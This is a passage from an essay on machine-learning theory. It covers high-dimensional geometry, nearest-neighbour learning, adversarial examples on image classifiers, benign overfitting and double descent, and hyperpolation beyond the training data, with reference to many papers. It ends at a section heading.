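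In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos warned that intuitions from a three-dimensional world often fail in higher dimensions. If an input consists of 100 yes-or-no features, a trillion examples cover only a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁸ of the possible inputs. He also argued that learning by similarity breaks down, because "in high dimensions all examples look alike".

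### When the nearest neighbour is still right

That last claim is too strong, because nearly equal distances can still carry information. Suppose two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions are each normally distributed as before, with centres 20 apart. Two points from the same class are typically 44.7 apart, and two from different classes about 49. The difference is only 10 per cent, but it is several times the spread of distances within each group. With 1,000 training points per class, a new point's nearest neighbour belongs to the correct class practically every time. If the difference between the classes is shared equally among the coordinates, any single coordinate would identify the class only 62 per cent of the time, but the distance combines the small differences in all 1,000.

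*The Curse Revisited* (2021) makes the same point about noisy data. In its simulations, the relative difference between the nearest and farthest distances shrinks to zero, but a point's nearest neighbour is still very probably the correct one if the true differences grow fast enough with dimension.

Domingos gives an example where this fails. Of 100 features, only two matter, and the answer is "yes" if both are present and "no" otherwise. He says that the 98 irrelevant features swamp these two and make the nearest neighbour's prediction effectively random, which is only a slight exaggeration. If all the features are independent coin flips and there are 1,000 training examples, copying the nearest neighbour's answer is right about 72 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" is right 75 per cent of the time.

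Nearness can predict the answer in high dimensions, but only if the differences that affect the answer make up enough of the distance between inputs. Curve fitting in one dimension always meets this condition, because the only input coordinate is the one that affects the answer.

### Learning by averaging neighbours

The simplest method that relies on nearness is to predict the average answer of the k nearest training points. Its error has two sources. Noise in the answers contributes a squared error of about 1/k, which favours a large k. The neighbours' distance from the new point also causes error, which favours a small k. Suppose the true function is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes faster than some fixed multiple of the distance moved. If n training points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the ball that contains the k nearest has a radius of about $(k/n)^{1/d}$, so this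 second squared error is at most about $(k/n)^{2/d}$. The two errors balance when k is about $n^{2/(2+d)}$, which gives

$$\text{squared error} \approx n^{-2/(2+d)}.$$

Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proves that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor if the function is known only to be Lipschitz. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the rate as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, which is the same result for the error before squaring.

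Halving the squared error therefore takes $2^{(2+d)/2}$ times as many samples, which is 4 times as many for d = 2 and 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, times as many for d = 100. Halving the error itself takes 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many in 100.

These figures describe the worst Lipschitz function, and many functions are far easier to learn. Suppose inputs have 1,000 normally distributed coordinates and the correct answer is the first coordinate. For a new input whose first coordinate is 1, averaging the 1,000 nearest of a million training points gives a prediction of about 0.08. The neighbours are so far away that their first coordinates are almost unrelated to the new input's, so the prediction is close to the average over all the data. A linear fit would recover the rule exactly from about 1,000 noise-free examples.

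The linear fit succeeds because it assumes much more about the function, and here the assumption is true. A network that does well on high-dimensional inputs must likewise rely on something besides smoothness, either in the data or in the kind of function it tends to learn.

### Accurate classifiers with errors close to almost every input

Someone who knows how an image classifier works can usually change a correctly labelled photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They conflict with the premise, which also suggests that a classifier that is right about nearly all inputs should make no errors close to a typical input.

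*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, tests whether high-dimensional geometry could be responsible for adversarial examples, using a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are points in 500 dimensions, each on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error.

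Gilmer and colleagues next searched for errors by starting at a random point and moving it along its sphere in whatever direction made the network less accurate. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Each error lies exactly on the sphere that the data came from, so these are not inputs from outside the data. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, although some may still have existed.

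A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid, given by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet at least 325 of its 500 values were outside that range. On a random input, every coordinate contributes a little to the sum, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An adversary can instead choose an input that lies along a single bad axis, where nothing cancels. With unlimited training data, this network did find a perfect solution.

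Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. The reason is that the surface of a high-dimensional sphere gathers around its equator, just as random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the sphere. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from the other points is a single round cap at one pole. In three dimensions, such a cap is small and on average about 1.2 away from a random point. In 500 dimensions, a cap containing 1 per cent of the surface extends down to about 0.1 above the equator. Since nearly all points are close to the equator, they are about 0.1 from an error. In general the average distance is at most about

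$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where μ is the error rate, n is here the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Doubling the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 means cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to about 2 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues compared three network designs with this limit and found that all came close to it, so the networks' errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

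The theorem still allows a robust classifier, since a classifier with no errors has none nearby. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes an almost perfect classifier for the two spheres. It relies on the concentration of distances, the same geometry that makes errors hard to avoid for another method. Two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64. Linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one large connected group and leaves the outer points isolated. This works with a modest amount of data, and an adversary's small changes hardly affect it.

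### Fragile features as a rival explanation

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label, but that small changes to the pixels can alter. People don't notice these patterns, but nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using them. The 2024 forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes one of their experiments, in which a network trained only on adversarial examples did well on unaltered test images. In the post's illustration, the training data are images of birds altered so that a classifier labels them as bicycles, and images of bicycles altered so that it labels them as birds. The network could hardly have learned to recognise real bicycles from these images unless the alterations carried information about bicycles.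 The explanation also accounts for why an image made to fool one network often fools others, since different networks can learn the same patterns.

The two explanations are compatible. The geometric one explains how close errors must be once there are any, and the feature one explains what causes them and why networks share them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* concludes that adversarial examples are mostly explainable by a combination of the two, and that better training methods may remove them. One commenter disagreed, arguing that training on adversarial examples only patches the symptoms. How much each explanation contributes for real images is probably still an open question in 2026, because the theorem covers only spheres and the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not measure how much of the problem fragile features account for.

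Small changes to an image can also mislead people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers to resist small changes and then looked for larger changes that still fooled them. These changes also altered the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes were at most 30 in pixel distance, whereas two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. So even when people decide the correct label, an image can be much closer to some images with a different label than to most images with the same one.

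### When a few directions dominate

The main objection to these conclusions is that the calculations assume data spread evenly in all directions, and real data usually aren't. Domingos himself describes a "blessing of non-uniformity", noting that nearest-neighbour methods work quite well on handwritten digits, even though each image has one dimension per pixel. How much non-uniformity helps depends on which conclusion is being considered.

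The concentration of distances and angles becomes weaker. If the variances in the different directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the calculation above still works for normally distributed data, but with the number of dimensions replaced by

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when all the variances are the same, and is much smaller when a few dominate. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 directions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. Then $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 39. Distances are about 63 with a spread of 7, or 11 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when the variances are equal. Angles typically differ from 90 degrees by about 9 degrees instead of 2.

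Correlation between coordinates does not guarantee such an improvement. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that distances concentrate more slowly when the dimensions are not independent. But when Beyer and colleagues simulated data in which every coordinate was correlated with every other, the distances behaved almost as they did for independent coordinates. Data on a two-dimensional plane behaved like two-dimensional data however many coordinates described them. The researchers also tested about 13,500 real images, each summarised by 64 numbers describing its colours. In 15 per cent of searches, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one. The contrast was far better than in the evenly spread data, though worse than in two or three dimensions.

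Averaging neighbours can take far fewer samples when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. Kpotufe proves that the d in the error rate is the intrinsic dimension of the data near the new input. If the data lie on a plane, halving the squared error therefore takes only 4 times as many samples, even if each input has 1,000 coordinates. If the data also vary slightly in other directions, the lower rate holds only until the neighbours are close enough for that variation to matter.

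The theorem about nearby errors weakens most. Gilmer and colleagues checked it on MNIST, where about 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation. They placed a hypothetical set of errors, containing 1 per cent of the images, at the far end of the direction with the most variation. This set was on average 6.59 away from an image, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST doesn't force errors to be that close, so something else, perhaps fragile features, must explain why they are. Training against adversarial examples had already raised the distance to an estimated 5.0 in another network, which had an error rate of 1.4 per cent.

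Errors can still be close to the images. When Gilmer and colleagues instead placed the errors along a direction with little variation, the error set contained only 0.01 per cent of the images, but the average distance from an image to the set was 0.084. When data vary more in some directions than in others, a classifier can keep its errors far away, but there are also many directions in which a tiny change produces an input unlike any in the training data.

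Domingos's example of irrelevant features doesn't depend on the data being spread evenly across directions. If the directions with the most variation are unrelated to the answer, they dominate the distances between points and make nearness less informative.

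## When fitting noisy data exactly does harm

The third premise is that a function flexible enough to fit every noisy training point predicts badly between them. The degree-ten polynomial, for example, rises to about 4.9 between two correct measurements of zero. Textbooks present this as a general rule. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

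Image classifiers are an exception to the rule that fitting noisy data exactly does harm. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) starts from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks to fit a set of images exactly. The networks did respectably on new images even when the researchers had made many of the training labels wrong.

### Degrees of damage

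Suppose each training answer is the true value plus random noise with variance σ². Nobody can predict the noise in a new answer, so we measure a model by its excess error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. In 2022 Mallinar and colleagues classified exact fits by how the excess error changes as the number of training examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess error falls to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Some authors call any overfitting that is not benign "harmful".

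The harm from fitting noisy data exactly can be limited, as Cover and Hart showed in 1967. They proved that copying the label of the nearest training point, which fits the training data exactly, makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier when there is enough data. For example, suppose there are two classes and 10 per cent of all labels are wrong at random. The copied label disagrees with the new one when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the best possible classifier.

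*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) adds that every exact fit stores all the noise in its training labels. Whether a fit does harm depends on how much of that noise affects predictions at new inputs, so we can't tell from a training error of zero whether a fit is harmful.

### Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises as the model starts to fit noise, then falls again. The peak comes roughly where the model becomes able to fit its training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues made this pattern, called double descent, famous in 2019. Wilson reproduces it by widening the layers of an image classifier, and credits Opper and colleagues with first describing it in 1989.

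Linear regression is the simplest place to see why. The prediction is a weighted sum of p features of the input, and training chooses the p weights using n examples. If p is larger than n, infinitely many choices fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, whose squared weights have the smallest sum. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and the vector y holds the training answers, this solution is

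$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Gradient descent arrives at the same weights if it starts with all of them at zero.

For independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, the average excess error due to noise is exactly σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. The table applies these formulas to n = 100 training examples. Its last column shows the error that would remain without noise, as a percentage of the error from always predicting zero, assuming the true rule uses only features the model has.

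| Parameters | Excess error from noise | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 σ² | 0% |
| 90 | 10 σ² | 0% |
| 110 | 11 σ² | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 σ² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 σ² | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 σ² | 99% |

With 100 parameters and 100 examples, only one set of weights fits the data exactly. Random training inputs barely vary in some directions, so fitting the noise there takes enormous weights. With 10,000 parameters, many sets of weights fit the same examples, including some with small weights. The textbook degree-ten polynomial fitted to eleven points is exactly at the peak in test error, because it has eleven coefficients, one for each point.

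Extra features therefore make the noise harmless, but here they also destroy the signal, because the minimum-norm solution spreads it over thousands of features that happen to match it on the training examples. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, call this effect "bleeding". They also proved that every method that fits noisy data exactly has some minimum error on new data because of the noise, and that under mild conditions this minimum falls to zero as features are added. Methods that prefer a few non-zero weights can find the signal if only a few features matter, but they also fit the noise with few features, which does more damage than spreading it over many.

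Double descent is not universal. Muthukumar and colleagues report that in one linear model, studied by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, it occurs when the useful features enter early and disappears when features enter at random. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work that produced curves with any number of peaks.

### Where the noise goes

A model can fit noisy data exactly and still keep the signal only if the data have a few strong directions for the signal and very many weak ones to absorb the noise. Suppose each input has one useful coordinate with variance 1 and a million unimportant ones, each with standard deviation 0.001. The true answer is a multiple of the useful coordinate, and there are 100 noisy training examples.

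The unimportant part of each input is then a vector of length about 1. Any two of these vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about ±0.001, for the same reason that random points in high dimensions are at right angles. If one training answer is too high by e, adding e times that input's unimportant part to the weights raises the prediction there by e, but changes the prediction at any other input by only about 0.001e. The 100 corrections have random signs, so together they change a new prediction by about 1 per cent of the typical noise, or 0.0001σ² in squared error.

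The useful coordinate loses about 1 per cent of its correct weight because the unimportant coordinates explain a little of the signal. Noise in its weight also adds about 0.01σ² to the squared error, but ordinary regression on that coordinate alone would have the same problem. The fit therefore passes through every noisy training point, but the noise barely changes its predictions elsewhere.

### The two effective ranks

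Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their perpendicular principal directions, from strongest to weakest. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they measure how many directions the remaining variance is spread over in two ways:

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \cdots}.$$

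If m equal directions remain, both are m. $R_0$ is the same as the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ that governs how strongly distances concentrate. Now let $k^*$ be the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least bn, where n is the number of training examples and b is a constant greater than 1. If $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of n, the average excess error satisfies

$$\text{excess error} \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

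where c is another constant. Bartlett and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the damage from noise that matches this up to constants. The term $k^*/n$ is the cost of estimating weights in the strong directions, and $n/R_{k^*}$ is the noise that leaks out of the weak ones. If $k^*$ is too large or no such k exists, the excess error is at least σ²/c, however many examples there are. Keeping the signal requires in addition that the total variance, relative to the strongest direction, be small compared with n. That ratio is $r_0$.

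Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have 10 directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. As long as any strong direction remains, $r_k$ is at most 20, far below 1,000. Once all ten are set aside, $r_{10}$ and $R_{10}$ are both a million. So $k^*$ is 10 (unless b is above 1,000), and the sum in brackets is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Fitting the noise therefore adds an error of about 1 per cent of the noise variance, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because Bartlett and colleagues leave the constants unspecified. Little of the signal is lost either, because $r_0$ is 20, which is small compared with 1,000.

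If there are infinitely many directions, each with half the variance of the one before, the total variance after the first k directions is twice that of direction k+1. So $r_k$ is 2 for every k and never reaches bn. Fitting noise does lasting damage here despite the infinite number of directions, because after the first few, each new direction has too little variance to absorb a useful share of the noise.

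Overfitting is rarely harmless when the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. If the variances fall as $1/i^\alpha$, with a further logarithmic factor $1/\ln^\beta(i+1)$, overfitting is harmless only when α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. Even then, the damage can shrink very slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. With β = 2, both terms in the formula shrink roughly as 1/ln n, so halving the damage requires squaring the number of examples. Overfitting is harmless under much broader conditions when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. A little independent variation in every coordinate can then be enough, and Bartlett and colleagues think harmless overfitting more typically occurs this way.

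The theorem assumes that the coordinates along the principal directions are independent after rescaling. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear regression on a huge set of features, but those features don't satisfy the assumption, so Bartlett and colleagues present their result as a step towards explaining networks. The amount of noise also matters. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) finds that memorising training answers seems necessary for the best predictions when the noise level σ² is close to zero, but does harm when it is large.

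### Smooth fits with few inputs

The directions in Bartlett's theorem are features, and a single input number x can supply any number of features, such as its powers. A problem with one input can therefore be high-dimensional in this sense, though common methods may not benefit from it.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied a method that predicts with a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. A bump's height at distance r from its centre is proportional to $e^{-cr}$, so a larger c makes it narrower. Among the sums that fit the data exactly, the method chooses the one with the smallest norm, which here measures roughness. They proved that, in any fixed odd dimension, the excess error almost certainly stays above a positive constant as data accumulate, whatever the value of c, even if it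 is chosen after seeing the data. They expect the same in even dimensions.

The proof treats narrow and wide bumps separately. If the bumps are much narrower than the gaps between training points, the function falls towards zero in the gaps and loses the signal. If they are wider, the function is smooth, so an error at a training point also affects the area around it. With n points in d dimensions, the typical gap is about $n^{-1/d}$, so each point's neighbourhood has a volume of about 1/n. Together, the n neighbourhoods always fill a fixed share of the space, so adding data makes the affected regions smaller but more numerous.

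*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) proves a similar result for a broad class of bumps, including Gaussians, when the training inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid.

Fitting noisy data exactly can do only mild damage, for example when straight lines join the points. The line's error at a fraction t of the way between two neighbours has variance σ²(t² + (1 − t)²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. This averages ⅔σ² over the gap. Adding points shortens the lines but doesn't change the average, so the overfitting is bounded.

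A ReLU network with one input is also made of straight segments, but Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, show that it can do worse. They analysed networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, choosing the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. To save kinks, such a network sometimes extends two steep segments until they meet above or below the data, which creates a spike. The damage depends on how one measures it:

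- The average absolute error stays within a constant multiple of the noise level, with probability close to 1.
- The average squared error grows without limit as points are added.
- If the training inputs are evenly spaced, both stay bounded.

The harm comes from random spacing, because two training points that are very close together but have different answers produce a very steep segment. A tall spike forms when a longer gap has a short gap on each side. The chance that both short gaps are smaller than a small fraction s of the typical gap is proportional to s², while the height of the spike is proportional to 1/s. If the error measure raises the height to the power q, the average is finite only for q below 2. Squared error is at the border, which suggests that it grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of points. In classification the height of a spike hardly matters, since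 only the sign of the output counts. Joshi and colleagues note that a parallel study by Kornowski and colleagues found bounded damage in that setting.

The most general result about smoothness is from February 2026. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, do not assume any particular method. They measure a function's roughness by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the average sizes of the function and its derivatives up to order k, where the averages use p-th powers. Take any function that fits the noisy data exactly and has a norm at most γ times the smallest possible. If k is between d/p and 1.5d/p, its excess error is at least

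$$C\,\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)},$$

where C does not depend on the number of examples. The proof again adds up damaged neighbourhoods around noisy points. So a preference for smooth functions isn't enough to make exact fitting harmless in a fixed dimension.

However, the bound weakens quickly for rougher functions. In three dimensions, with k = 2 and p = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling the permitted roughness divides the guaranteed harm by 64. A function far rougher than necessary could avoid the harm entirely.

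### A polynomial of degree 10,000

Some very high-degree polynomials seem to fit noisy data exactly without harm, but others fail badly. One run used 50 measurements, at random positions between −1 and 1, of a wavy function with two nearly vertical stretches. The measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The only polynomial of degree 49 or less that passed through every point had a root-mean-square error of about 67 million. This is the textbook result, and it is at its worst here because the number of coefficients equals the number of points.

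At degree 10,000, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the points, and the minimum-norm solution depends on the basis. With the powers 1, x, x², ..., the fit is even worse than at degree 49. With Legendre polynomials, which oscillate faster as their degree rises and are uncorrelated with each other over the interval, the typical error is only 0.216. A polynomial of degree 5, which cannot fit the noise exactly, does about equally well at 0.212. With 600 measurements, the highest degrees in the Legendre basis beat all the low ones, partly because low-degree polynomials cannot follow the steep stretches.

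Both bases can express exactly the same polynomials, so flexibility alone does not explain the difference, but effective rank may. When x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the Legendre polynomial of degree k has a mean square of 1/(2k + 1), which falls slowly and leaves thousands of weak directions to absorb noise. The theorem does not strictly apply, because features computed from one number aren't independent. But if we use its formula with the constants set to 1, $k^*$ is 7, $R_{k^*}$ is about 370, and the damage for 50 points is about 0.28σ². High powers of x, by contrast, are nearly zero except close to −1 and 1, and $x^{100}$ is almost the same function as $x^{102}$, so the principal directions of the powers of x weaken very quickly, much like the variances that halve at every step.

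This does not contradict the results on smooth fits, because a polynomial of degree 10,000 can change direction thousands of times between −1 and 1. It can stay near the true curve except for a narrow spike to reach each noisy point.

In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem based on this idea. They add a small, very narrow bump to a wide one, so that the wide bumps fit the signal and the narrow ones fit the noise. With suitable widths and heights, the minimum-norm exact fit approaches the true function in any fixed dimension, including one. They conclude that harmless overfitting depends on whether the fitted function can change fast enough, rather than on dimension.

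Haas and colleagues also tested this on networks with 20,000 hidden units and 15 noisy points on a circle. A standard ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly and generalised poorly. When they added a rapid sine wave with a height of about 0.014 to the activation function, the network still fitted every point but came close to the best possible test error. Removing the sine part after training left a smooth curve near the true one, so it had absorbed the noise. They say it remains unclear how to do the same for more complex networks and datasets.

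### Dimension or basis

The textbook picture of overfitting misleads both because of how it fits the curve and because it has only one input. The curve swings wildly because it has as many coefficients as points and, at higher degrees, because it is built from powers of x. Having one input doesn't cause the swings, since straight lines between the same points stay within the range of the data and a fit using Legendre polynomials can do well. But with one input, an exact fit to noisy data is almost harmless only if it has extremely narrow spikes, which common methods don't produce.

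Fitting noisy data exactly without doing harm is much easier in high dimensions. In the theorem of Haas and colleagues, the narrow bumps can have a width of about $n^{-2/d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 training points, that is 10⁻⁸ in one dimension and 0.83 in 100 dimensions. The logarithmic factor makes both about 20 times narrower, but the bumps in 100 dimensions are still not very sharp. Each noisy point can also affect a much smaller share of the volume around it. If it spoils predictions only within half the distance to its nearest neighbour, it spoils half the volume within the full distance in one dimension, but only about 10⁻³⁰ of it in 100.

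The results for fixed dimension may therefore have little bearing on images. Although 784 is a fixed dimension, the theorems apply as the number of examples grows without limit, and they do not establish how the guaranteed damage changes with dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network overfits harmlessly when the dimension exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples, which is far more than any image dataset has. They describe the range between fixed and very high dimension as an open question. In Mallinar's own simulations, neural networks showed bounded damage, so for practical networks the third premise is probably right that fitting noise does harm but wrong that the harm is disastrous.

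### Wilson's case against a special mystery

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to deep learning or very mysterious. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of x, fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a much older method closely related to the sums of bumps above, reproduces Zhang's experiment with wrong labels. Double descent appears in a plain linear model. Wilson explains all three results by a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the model can express almost anything, but training favours some of the functions that fit over others.

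Wilson also argues that decades-old theory covers these cases. One example is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function h in a countable collection:

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the expected error on new data, $\hat R(h)$ is the training error, Δ is the range of possible errors, and $P(h)$ is the weight given to h before seeing the data. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If shorter descriptions get more weight, a huge network can have a good guarantee as long as it compresses well. Wilson cites a similar bound that guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

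The historical part of the argument is convincing, since nearly every result in this section concerns linear regression, polynomials or sums of bumps. But Wilson's definition of "benign overfitting" is weaker than Bartlett's. It requires only that a model can fit noise and still generalises well on structured data. A model can meet this definition without ever fitting noisy data harmlessly. In the Gaussian process experiment, accuracy falls steadily as more labels are altered. Wilson's example penalty also grows by a fixed factor with each power of x, which has the same effect as making each feature weaker than the last by a fixed factor. By Bartlett's criterion, features that weaken in this way absorb noise badly.

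The bound has a similar limit. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random. A function that fits every label has to encode which ones are wrong and what they were changed to, which takes about 0.79 bits per example on average. The length of its description therefore grows in proportion to n, and the square root stops shrinking. Even with unlimited data, the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 52 per cent, when the lowest possible error is 10 per cent. The bound can explain why a flexible model does well on mostly clean data, but not why fitting the noise would be harmless.

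## What networks do beyond their training data

The fourth premise is that beyond its training data, a fitted function keeps following its own formula and is usually wrong. For a curve drawn on a page, "beyond" can only mean further left or right, along the one input coordinate that varied in training. With many coordinates, a new input can also differ from the training inputs in a direction along which those inputs never varied. This has no equivalent in the curve-fitting picture, but it can be the normal case in high dimensions.

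### Leaving the flat subspace of the data

The philosopher Toby Ord calls prediction in such a direction "hyperpolation" in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). He defines it as prediction outside the affine hull, the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. The affine hull extends the convex hull by allowing negative weights, provided the weights still add up to 1. Ord reserves "extrapolation" for points inside the affine hull but outside the convex hull, whereas by the usual definition hyperpolation is a kind of extrapolation. For two training inputs in a plane, prediction is interpolation on the segment between them, extrapolation on the rest of the line through them, and hyperpolation everywhere else.

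Ord's main example shows that this can work. Suppose measurements along a line follow the curve cos √(x² + 400). If the line is a slice through a plane at y = −20, the seemingly arbitrary 400 is y², and the whole surface could be cos √(x² + y²), which describes circular ripples. The surface has a simpler formula than the slice. Extrusion, a cruder method that works for any curve, copies the curve unchanged in the new direction, so that f(x, y) = f(x). Both surfaces fit the measurements perfectly, but at the centre of the ripples the rippled surface has the value 1 and the extruded surface about 0.41.

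In an online discussion of Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, one reader objected that hyperpolation works only where the data are a slice of something simpler, whereas people can interpolate between any set of points. Someone replied that extrusion is fully general, but admitted that it is boring. Ord partly concedes the objection in the paper, suggesting that slices of something simpler may be the only cases with a best answer other than extrusion. The objection seems right, although interpolation also needs the assumption that the function changes slowly between the points. If the function also changes slowly in the new direction, extrusion works close to the slice, but there is no general method for going far from it.

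Some AI systems turn a photograph into a short film, which is hyperpolation from a single moment into time. Ord attributes their success to training on films. Each film contains a complete hyperpolation, so the system can learn how photographs usually continue and apply this to a new one. It therefore hyperpolates from the photograph without hyperpolating from its training data.

### 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions

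Suppose that training inputs again have 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, but that there are only 100 inputs. Together with the centre, they span a 100-dimensional subspace, and no training input varies in the 900 directions perpendicular to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction n/p of the squared length of any fixed vector. The subspace spanned by the training inputs therefore contains, on average, 10 per cent of a new input's squared length.

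The other 90 per cent of a new input's squared length lies in directions that never varied in training. This share varies little between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A typical new input has a squared length of 1,000, so the part inside the subspace is about 10 long and the part outside is about 30 long. Almost every new input therefore requires hyperpolation, even though it comes from the same source as the training data.

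Two different training inputs are enough to span a line, so they leave no direction unexplored. In three dimensions, 100 inputs leave a direction unexplored only if they all lie on one plane.

Minimum-norm regression makes no use of the unexplored directions, because its weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs and so are zero in every direction perpendicular to all of them. Two new inputs that differ only in the 900 unexplored directions get the same prediction, which is extrusion in 900 directions at once. If the correct answer is the first coordinate, the model fits all 100 training examples exactly, but its weight on that coordinate averages 0.1 instead of 1, so its predictions on new inputs are nearly useless. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the share of the signal lost as 1 − n/p, which is the 90 per cent already seen for 100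 examples and 1,000 parameters.

A linear model's formula does not force it to ignore these directions. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that an exact fit leaves the weights in them free. So even for the simplest model, the formula and the data do not fully determine the weights, and the training method has to determine the rest.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the first set of weights. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to those weights, so the weights keep their random starting values in directions that the training data leaves unexplored. The network's output therefore varies randomly with changes in these directions. If half of the hidden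 units are active and 90 per cent of the directions are unexplored, the theorem implies that the output changes at a rate of at least 0.47 per unit of distance in the most sensitive unexplored direction. An adversary can choose this direction, whereas a random unexplored direction has only about a thirtieth of the effect.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small step in an unexplored direction can flip the predicted class, but the proof applies only when there are far more unexplored directions than hidden units. With 900 unexplored directions, it covers networks with at most three hidden units. Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the network less sensitive to such steps.

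Photographs, unlike evenly spread data, vary mainly along a small share of the possible directions. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90 per cent of the variation in CIFAR-10. Photographs therefore differ from one another mostly along directions in which the training data vary a great deal.

### Straight lines far from the data

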